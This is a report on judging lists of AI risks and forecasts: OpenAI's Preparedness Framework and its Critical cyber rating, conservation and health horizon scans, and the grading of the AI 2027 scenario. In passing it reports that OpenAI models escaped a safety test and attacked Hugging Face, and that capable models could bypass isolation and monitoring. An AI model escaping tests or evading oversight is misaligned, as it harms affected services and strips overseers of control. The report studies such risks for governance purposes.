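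Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them. The Critical rating seems justified, particularly as OpenAI also tested the model on a real browser and operating system, which avoids some of the weaknesses of a simulation. But the rating means that a model can do these things to many well-protected systems, not to all of them.

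### What the early choice achieved

OpenAI had been tracking cybersecurity for more than two and a half years when Astra reached Critical. The choice therefore succeeds on the first question of validation, whether the listed concern materialised. But it is only modest evidence for the five criteria, because cybersecurity was an obvious choice and a much cruder method would probably have picked it too.

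Forecasts of the pace did worse. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An early critique of version 2 of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

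In response to the finding, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools inside the company from 7 August, and it imposed its strictest security on work involving the model. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being monitored. The cause of the two-week pause in some of its training is less clear, because OpenAI attributes its slowdown both to the Astra finding and to its models' attack on Hugging Face.

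OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It continued smaller training runs and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt development until safeguards had been specified depends on when the rule began to apply, which OpenAI decided.

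The Hugging Face attack also exposed a limitation of thresholds based on capability. Astra, the first model rated Critical, had no part in the attack, so the models that escaped their test were less capable. OpenAI had warned in version 2 of its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could bypass isolation and monitoring. Yet before the attack, the company did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools.

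### Whether "measurable" excludes slow harms

Critics most often complain that a requirement like OpenAI's favours sudden, technical dangers. A hacking test produces a result within days, whereas a loss of trust or a growing dependence on chatbots may take years to appear and have many causes besides AI. If only measurable risks get attention, perhaps nobody will develop ways to measure the others.

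In OpenAI's defence, requiring developers to measure a risk that nobody can measure would produce little but paperwork. A developer could report any score it liked and claim the risk was under control. OpenAI is supposed to develop better tests for the risks on its research list until they qualify for tracking. But all five entries are technical abilities or behaviours of models, not slow social harms. A risk that fails the last criterion would also stay off the tracked list however good the tests became.

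It also matters who can best measure a harm. A labour ministry can monitor job losses better than OpenAI can, so leaving job losses out of a developer's framework does little damage as long as the ministry monitors them. This argument is much weaker for emotional dependence, because the developer holds the conversation logs. OpenAI studies how its models affect emotional well-being, but outside the framework, where no threshold obliges it to act on the results.

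The EU code handles this better because a risk without a suitable capability test can stay on the list under other criteria. But this flexibility also lets a developer define an acceptable level of harm to mental health in vague terms that would be hard to check, and it makes the risk easier to dismiss at the start.

### Whether developers should choose their own lists

Persuasion is the main example for critics who think developers should not choose which risks to track. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked it, but OpenAI removed it in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates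 influence operations.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, accepts that society has to deal with much of this, but not with the extreme cases. In the framework's first version, Critical persuasion was an ability that no society could be expected to handle on its own, and even High persuasion was roughly enough to change the course of a country. The commentary argues that "you need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". That argument is convincing for the extreme cases, which would meet any sensible definition of severe harm. Cybersecurity was likewise added to the list years before a model could do much damage.

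OpenAI also decides how its rules apply. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Written criteria let outsiders check OpenAI's work, as AISI did, but only on risks OpenAI has already chosen to track. AISI could confirm that Astra belonged in the Critical category for hacking, but the framework has no category for persuasion. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that it wants stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before release. This would make the measurements more independent, but OpenAI would still decide which risks are on the list unless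 those institutions could also choose what to evaluate.

The EU code limits developers' discretion by making four risks mandatory. Harmful manipulation is one of them, so a signatory has to assess it and set measurable risk tiers for it, even if the signatory's own framework leaves it out. Developers decide which other risks to track. The Delphi panel consistently ranked concentration of power among the most severe risks, but the code lists it only as an example to consider, and it is absent from both of OpenAI's lists. A developer is also poorly placed to judge this risk, because it might be one of the companies gaining the power.

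Regulators could narrow this gap without writing the whole list themselves. Signatories already have to describe to the AI Office how they identified their risks, but the public sees at most a summary. If developers also published the risks they considered and rejected, with the criterion each failed, outsiders could challenge individual decisions. They could also see which rejected risks a health ministry, labour ministry or competition authority should monitor instead.

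## Checking a horizon scan ten years later

A published list of rejected risks would become more useful with age, because outsiders could see which rejections had been mistakes. Most lists of AI risks are still new, but conservation scientists have run a horizon scan every year since 2009, and by 2019 they had reviewed what happened to the 15 topics in the first one. Health care researchers have also counted an early-warning system's misses and false alarms.

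The conservation scans grew out of an unpleasant surprise over biofuels. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in 2006 and that the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, thought they could have seen the issue coming if anyone had been looking.

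### From 96 suggestions to 15 topics

The 17th scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, appeared in January 2026. Each of the 26 panellists put forward two to five issues that were ideally little known and might affect biodiversity within five to ten years. They drew on their own research and consulted about 700 people. One suggestion was that weight-loss drugs could reduce demand for beef and therefore for pasture. Another concerned the fibre-optic cable that some military drones trail to avoid jamming. Each kilometre of the Ukrainian front line may have 2,900 km of abandoned cable, enough to kill birds and mammals.

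The panellists submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six about current changes in funding and merged some duplicates, which left 88 to score. Each panellist privately gave every issue between 1 and 1,000 points for its novelty and potential impact. Since people tire towards the end of a long list, the organisers handed out the list in three different orders. They then converted the points to ranks, so a panellist who gave high marks to everything had no more influence than a strict one.

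An issue could lose its place on the shortlist as too well known if more than 55% of the panellists had heard of it, though anyone could argue for keeping it. The panel ended up with 35 issues. Each member investigated four or five that they had not submitted, and in September 2025 the panel discussed all 35 at a workshop and scored them again. The 15 with the best median ranks became the published scan. Earlier scans had used averages, which one person can distort. If five panellists rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th, its average rank is 19.6 but its median rank is 5.

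The novelty rule can exclude serious threats. Sutherland and colleagues left out cuts to research funding because these are already happening and widely discussed, though they may well do more harm to conservation than drone cables. A scan of AI risks with the same rule would probably omit cyberattacks, so it could add to a list of risks to monitor but couldn't replace it.

### What became of the 2009 topics

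The first scan was smaller. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues started with 61 issues, discussed 41 and kept 15. These included microplastic pollution, laboratory-grown meat, mobile phones as environmental sensors, the spread of Indo-Pacific lionfish in the Caribbean, and volcanoes emerging from under melting ice.

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) briefly reviewed the evidence on each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style procedure to score how much its importance had changed. Five topics, including microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensing, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. Changes in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from coastal waters were among the topics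 that had not grown in importance.

The reviewers also repeated a survey of 12 conservation organisations. In 2010, about three-quarters of those surveyed had not heard of microplastic pollution, and about half had not heard of synthetic meat. This is the strongest evidence in the scan's favour, because a warning is more useful when few of the people who need it already know about the danger.

By 2018, awareness had increased, most of all for microplastics and synthetic meat. The share of organisations working on a topic rose for nine of the 15 topics and fell for six. The survey covered so few organisations that one changing its plans moves the share by about eight percentage points. A fall also isn't necessarily bad, since an organisation should stop working on a topic that has come to nothing. The survey can't show whether the scan caused any of these changes, because news about microplastics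 was widespread by then. The scanners think their choice of topics probably coincided with wider awareness more often than it caused it.

Across ten years of scans, Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence that participants' expertise was related to the topics they identified. This is mildly reassuring for anyone choosing a panel who worries that panellists just promote their own subjects. But nearly all the participants were interested in conservation, so we can't know from this what a quite different group would have noticed. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies.

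### What "11 of 15" does not establish

If moderate effects count, 11 of the 15 topics (73%) developed. Sutherland and Ockendon generously describe this as "almost all" of the topics increasing in importance.

Eight of the nine people who wrote the 2019 review had also written the 2009 scan, so they were largely assessing their own work. The ninth, Nancy Ockendon, helped to organise later scans. Counting articles leaves less room for wishful thinking than deciding whether an effect is "moderate", but it measures attention more than harm. It also needs a comparison, because a topic whose papers doubled in a decade only kept pace if the number of papers on all environmental subjects doubled too.

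The newest scan, for 2026, includes a shorter review of the 2016 issues that shows how generous such judgements can be. Sutherland, Broad and colleagues listed artificial superintelligence among the 15 topics in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*. The 2026 scan describes the issue as having developed rapidly, but most of its evidence concerns software that identifies species and processes images and sound recordings, which is important to conservation but is not superintelligence. If the panel had written down in 2016 what would count as the issue emerging, the reviewers would have had less room for interpretation. The reviewers also discussed only six of the 15 issues from that year.

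The 73% also has no baseline. The 2009 panel set aside 46 issues. If 34 of them (74%) had developed just as much, the panel could have done equally well by choosing its 15 topics at random.

Checking those 46 would help, but they are not a control group, because the panel did not sort the issues at random. It gave low scores both to obscure issues that seemed unimportant and to important ones that were already well known. If a well-known threat later did great damage, leaving it out would look like a mistake, even though the panel had followed its own rules. A fairer comparison would use the issues that narrowly missed the final list, excluding any the panel dropped as too familiar.

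Fifteen topics is also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from the topics this method produces, the 95% confidence interval around 73% would run from about 48% to 89%.

The review did not count important issues that the scan had missed. The 2026 scan contains a possible example from a later period. Models predicted that the surface of the Southern Ocean would keep getting less salty, but satellite observations show that it has been getting saltier since 2015. The annual scans continued throughout that decade, and the 2026 scan lists the reversal as an "unanticipated change". Perhaps no panel could have found it sooner, because ocean scientists had not expected it, but it would still have been a miss for a government deciding what to monitor.

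A topic that hasn't emerged is not necessarily an error, because people may have acted in time to prevent it. The stated aim of the 2009 scan was "not to predict the future" but to find issues early enough for research and policy to respond. The 2016 scan listed the risk of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. A reviewer who counted only damaged fish stocks would record a false alarm. Sutherland and colleagues say it isn't possible to determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

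### Hits, misses and false alarms

Doctors face a similar problem when they assess a diagnostic test, and need to count four kinds of result. In an invented example, a panel considers 100 concerns about AI and flags 20. Five years later, independent reviewers decide which of the 100 have proved important.

| | Proved important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
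| Not flagged | 2 misses | 78 correct rejections | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of important concerns that the panel flagged, which was 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unimportant concerns that it did not flag, which was 78 of 90, or 87%. Neither is very informative alone, because a panel that flagged everything would have 100% sensitivity but zero specificity.

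A reader of the panel's list may care more about its positive predictive value, the share of flagged concerns that proved important. Here it is 8 of 20, or 40%. The conservation scan's 73% is also a positive predictive value, since the review covered only the topics in the top row. The scan's sensitivity could still be high or low. If it missed four important issues, it caught 11 of 15 (73%), but if it missed 44, it caught 11 of 55 (20%).

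Even a complete table covers only the concerns that somebody proposed. If another ten important concerns had never reached the panel, it would have caught 8 of 20, and its sensitivity would have been 40% instead of 80%. Better scoring could not have fixed this, because the panel missed those concerns when it was collecting ideas.

### Early warnings in health care

Health services scan for new drugs, devices and tests to evaluate them before they come into general use. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) used the methods for assessing diagnostic tests to judge Britain's main early-warning system, the National Horizon Scanning Centre. They compared the centre's predictions about the impact of new technologies with what experts thought three to five years later.

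| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged technologies that had little impact) | 98% | 92–99% |

The percentages fit a sample of about 122 technologies, of which only 7 had a significant impact. That would mean the centre flagged 5 of those 7, along with 31 that had little impact. The sensitivity has a wide interval because it is calculated from only those 7 technologies.

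The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who predicted that none of the technologies would matter would have been right about 94% of them. The centre's warnings were more useful than the 14% suggests. Only about 6% of all the technologies mattered, so the warnings more than doubled the chance of finding an important one. Six false alarms for every hit may be acceptable if each takes a few days of an analyst's time, but they would be much harder to accept if each delayed a useful product.

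Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, with two caveats. Expert opinion is an imperfect standard for judging it. Early-warning systems also exist mainly to help control how new technologies spread, so a successful warning can reduce the impact it predicted, as may have happened with Arctic fishing.

The gap between the health scanners' 14% success rate and the conservation scanners' 73% doesn't show that the health scanners are worse. The two groups defined success differently and waited different lengths of time before checking, and nobody from outside scored the conservation topics.

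A more recent Spanish evaluation, *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler test. It checked how many of the 338 emerging non-drug technologies that Spain's system identified between 2016 and 2023 later received a full assessment. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, 31% had, and the system had identified all of them three years beforehand, which is useful notice. But a full assessment shows that officials considered a technology worth studying, not that it changed health care, and the scan may have prompted some of the assessments. The analysis also doesn't report how many fully assessed technologies the scan had missed. The 31% could rise, because technologies identified in 2022 or 2023 had little time to be assessed.

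Predicting when something will happen is a separate skill, and it is difficult even for well-informed people. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked drug companies' predictions of when their own products would be licensed in Europe. The drugs were in late development and all were licensed, but only 26 of 108 predictions (24%) were right to within a month. The companies were better at predicting when they would apply for the licence (44%), which is at least partly under their control.

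Of 45 licence dates predicted more than two years ahead, 9 (20%) were right and 30 were too early. Predictions made two years ahead or less were only slightly better, with 17 of 63 (27%) right. The paper's abstract gives 65% for these later predictions, but that is their share of all the accurate predictions. Companies usually misjudged when their own drugs would be approved, so a panel on AI risks should not expect to predict the month in which a new kind of harm will appear. Reviewers should score the panel's choice of risks separately from its predictions of timing.

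### What a scan of AI risks could copy

Much of this would be cheap to copy. Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's annual budget at £9,000.

The organisers of an AI scan should keep the whole long list, with the scores and the reason for each rejection. Before publishing, they should also write down what evidence would show that each issue had emerged. For emotional dependence on chatbots, it might be a national survey in which at least 5% of teenagers say they have given up seeing friends for a chatbot. Setting the threshold in advance would let people argue about it before anyone knew the result.

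People who took no part in the scan should score the issues. The organisers could give them the chosen and rejected issues in one shuffled list, without revealing which were which. To find harms the scan missed, a second team that had never seen it could compile its own list from incident reports, court cases and official statistics.

The survey of organisations is also worth copying. Surveyors could ask regulators which decision they had changed because of an issue, as well as whether they had heard of it and were working on it. The surveyors should also record new laws and safeguards that might have prevented a listed harm.

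A first attempt could use an existing list of risks. The OECD's expert group listed 38 and presented ten as priorities in 2024. An outside team could now check whether those ten have developed more than the other 28. The result would need careful interpretation, because many of the risks were already familiar and the group was choosing priorities for governments rather than looking for novel issues. Still, it would provide the comparison that the conservation review lacks.

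People who scan for AI risks can't wait ten years to check their results. Many conservation problems develop slowly. Lionfish, for example, first appeared off the eastern United States in 1992 and began to spread much faster only after they reached the Bahamas in 2004. By contrast, AI overtook the lowest capability level in the British government's scenarios for 2030 four months after the government published them. If reviewers waited until 2036 to check a scan from 2026, governments and developers would already have made the decisions the scan was meant to inform. The organisers would also have repeated any flaw in their method for a decade before learning of it.

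Checks after one, two and five years would be more useful, but early checks favour sudden harms. After a year, a wave of cyberattacks would count as a hit, while a gradual loss of professional skills would look like a false alarm. Reviewers therefore need a category for issues it is too early to judge, with a date for reviewing them again. In the meantime, they can check whether an indicator has moved in the direction the panel expected. For skills, the indicator could be how well junior doctors read scans with the AI software switched off.

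One early check of 15 topics would prove little. But a panel that scanned every year with the same definitions would have 60 topics to examine after four years, and could start correcting its method long before then. Readers can check AI 2027 even earlier, by judging each claim as its date passes.

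## Scoring a detailed scenario: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then its research, and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, more hopeful ending, people slow down in time.

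Unlike the British government's scenarios, *AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore included dates and numbers wherever they could, such as a test score by mid-2025 or a company's revenue by the end of the year, which readers can compare with what happened.

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the draft away and did it all again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar story about the years to 2026 in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.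 He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

People often misunderstand the title of AI 2027. When the scenario was published, its forecasts had 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to match people at most cognitive work, but the median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think it more likely than not that AI will take longer. Events running a little behind the scenario would therefore roughly match the forecasts.

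### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was the first full grading of the scenario. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the story for each numerical prediction. A score of 1 means the world was on pace, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
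|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

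The bug-fixing score rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Most measures of computing power were on pace. The graders estimated that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

Overall, they concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends on how they combined the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Using categories is sensible because they are most unsure about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

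The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The corrected version is more useful for learning how fast AI is moving, but the forecast should be judged by the published curve because readers had no other.

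The grading also produced new dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

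Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. As AI 2027 predicted, AI agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents took off. Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The graders admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

### Later gradings and revised forecasts

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Part of this rise may come from a change in what they counted, since they had dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one about fixing bugs. Dropping them makes sense for measuring current speed, but anyone judging how good the forecast was should still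 count the old misses.

The August grading found that AI 2027's biggest error was about public opinion. AI 2027 predicted that AI would become much more important to voters, but the survey chosen to measure this showed no change. The grading questions whether it was the right survey.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by a consultant in Hamburg with no link to the project, covers 53 predictions. In April 2026 it classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only starting to show evidence, and 9 were too early to test. Predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track made up 51% of all 53, or 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker is not fully independent, because its owner uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one reference point.

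Naam disputes the scenario's picture of what AI can do. He puts the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated such lengths more than 100-fold. As he acknowledges, the forecast concerned benchmark-style tasks, and its authors had warned that real work might be different. His figures therefore don't show that the forecast was wrong, but they do weaken the inference from good benchmark results to automating a company's research. Even so, METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up shows that AI can make a difference without reliably finishing long tasks.

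The team's forecasts are mostly about when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The expected dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one.

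The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also introduced a simpler way to forecast the automated coder, based on how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The method subtracts 1 from this speed-up, projects the result forward at a constant doubling time, and finds when the speed-up reaches 20. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The result of the subtraction then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

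Nobody knows the current speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, but they may well be exaggerating. With the same doubling time, starting from 4 gives a date around September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. A better measurement of the current speed-up would therefore narrow the forecast by more than a year, which makes the speed-up a good candidate for monitoring.

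The team updated its forecasts again after METR's report on Anthropic appeared in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the move towards earlier dates but complains that people should have made much of it months earlier.

### Right danger, wrong date

A government choosing which risks to monitor mainly needs to know whether the dangers in the scenario are real, and a scenario can be right about a danger but wrong about its date.

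Hacking is the scenario's clearest success. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that training a model to write code would also make it a good hacker. According to the *AI 2027 Tracker*, they predicted that a model would find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself in early 2027, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so about a year earlier. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. A government that used the scenario to choose which risks to monitor would have been right to choose hacking, but it would have started late if it had relied on the scenario's dates. Adjusting those dates to the 65% pace from the February grading would have made the delay worse, because it moves the prediction to about the end of 2027, more than a year and a half after the event. The 65% figure is an average over test scores, revenue and computing power, which is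 not a safe guide to when a particular danger will arrive.

The tracker's owner concludes that risks are generally arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. This is worth taking seriously, but the evidence is thin because only three of the 53 predictions were ahead of schedule and only four were behind.

The story's predictions about China and about security both failed, with opposite implications for risk. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign of this, which is some evidence that the race between the two countries is less intense than in the story. The story also has OpenBrain protected by then against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached that level, because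 neither company is secure against current AI agents. Real companies are therefore more exposed than the fictional one, which is a reason to worry more about theft. Counting only hits and misses would hide this difference between the two failures. The story's prediction that Chinese spies will steal OpenBrain's best model isn't due until early 2027.

AI 2027 was too reassuring about loss of control in the near future. It predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project counts this only as a possible counterexample, since users had partly provoked it. A year later OpenAI's models escaped a safety test and attacked Hugging Face. The scenario includes nothing so serious until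 well into 2027. But its central concern is an AI system that has lasting goals of its own and hides them from its developers, and breaking out of a test while pursuing a task does not show that a model has such goals.

These checks all start from the story, so they can't reveal what it left out. That was also the main gap in the review of the 2009 conservation scan. Observer (2026) suggests one possible omission. Kokotajlo and colleagues placed economic disruption at the end of 2026, but unemployment among recent American graduates was already 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. The article attributes this to AI taking over entry-level tasks. The two figures alone don't establish that, because new job seekers could be worse off for other reasons. Still, a scenario writer could easily overlook gradual pressure on junior staff because it makes for dull reading.

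### How other forecasters did

Even if events have been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, nearly all other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

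Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The worst forecasts were about unsolved math problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

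Todd therefore ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred. It underestimated revenue, however. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's conclusion has exceptions. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, forecasters expected the best bug-fixing score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. People mainly underestimated how well AI would do on hard technical problems and how much customers would pay for it.

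OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues cite this as an example of why benchmarks need independent oversight. It is also an objection to Todd's example, but a weaker one now that AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

Scores for other forecasts are hard to compare with these. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay that also predicted human-level AI by 2027, found three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fall away. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each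 verdict.

Because of the direction of these errors, a team that had relied on superforecasters to decide when to start monitoring a risk would usually have started too late. It makes sense to prepare for the early end of the range, at least where preparing takes few resources.

### Why detail misleads

A good score on the early chapters is weak evidence about the ending, though it makes the whole story feel more likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it would still be only about 35%.

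People tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because each detail makes it easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with people attending a conference on forecasting. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The average estimate for both events happening was more than three times as high as the estimate for the break in relations alone, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them.

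Working through several scenarios can also make too many of them seem likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which specialists estimated the chances of various futures for Canada and Japan before and after imagining them in detail. Afterward, they raised so many of their estimates that the total came to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among flexible thinkers, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other work, apparently because they could easily see how each future might come about. An official who studied all five British scenarios closely might also overestimate their combined probability. A simple precaution is to write down probabilities before and after the exercise and make each set add up to 100%.

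None of this makes the dangers in a story less likely. Someone could steal an AI model in many ways that *AI 2027* doesn't describe, so a theft is more likely than the particular theft it describes. A government should therefore estimate the probability of the harm by any route, and use the story to find points along one route to watch for warning signs.

Scenarios may also improve judgement, and a few controlled experiments have tested this. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that management students who went through a full scenario-planning process were less influenced by how a choice was worded. In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), transport experts judged long-term investments before and after considering scenarios. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, but it led them to prefer more flexible options. This is encouraging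 for scenario planners, since flexibility is the main benefit they promise. However, both studies measured what people thought or chose, not whether their decisions turned out well.

A similar experiment on AI risks would be cheap. Half of a group of officials could read *AI 2027*, and the other half could read a list of the same predictions with a probability for each. Each half would then choose five risks to monitor. Two years later, independent reviewers could compare the choices with what had happened. The first half might choose better because a story shows how one risk leads to another, or worse because its members remember only the dramatic risks.

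### The largest predictions are still open

The predictions whose dates have passed are mostly the least controversial ones. According to a post on Alexander's blog, summarised in a wiki entry on *AI 2027*, the early predictions mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones depend on the disputed theory that AI will rapidly improve itself.

Sarma and colleagues make the same objection to the whole field in their chapter on validation. Human-level AI would arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Skill at short-term, well-defined questions, such as next year's test scores, doesn't guarantee skill at distant and vague ones. It is also unclear whether to trust AI researchers, who understand the technology, or superforecasters, who understand forecasting. In a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts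 and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Todd's results suggest that AI experts now have some advantage over superforecasters, but only on questions that settle within a year or two.

Sarma and colleagues accordingly rate trends in computing power and investment as the most reliable kind of evidence, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as the least reliable. They also think it matters little in practice whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is true for deciding whether to prepare at all, but less true for a regulator that needs two years to hire staff and obtain access to company data.

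The other objection is that forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a shared target, which made it partly self-fulfilling.

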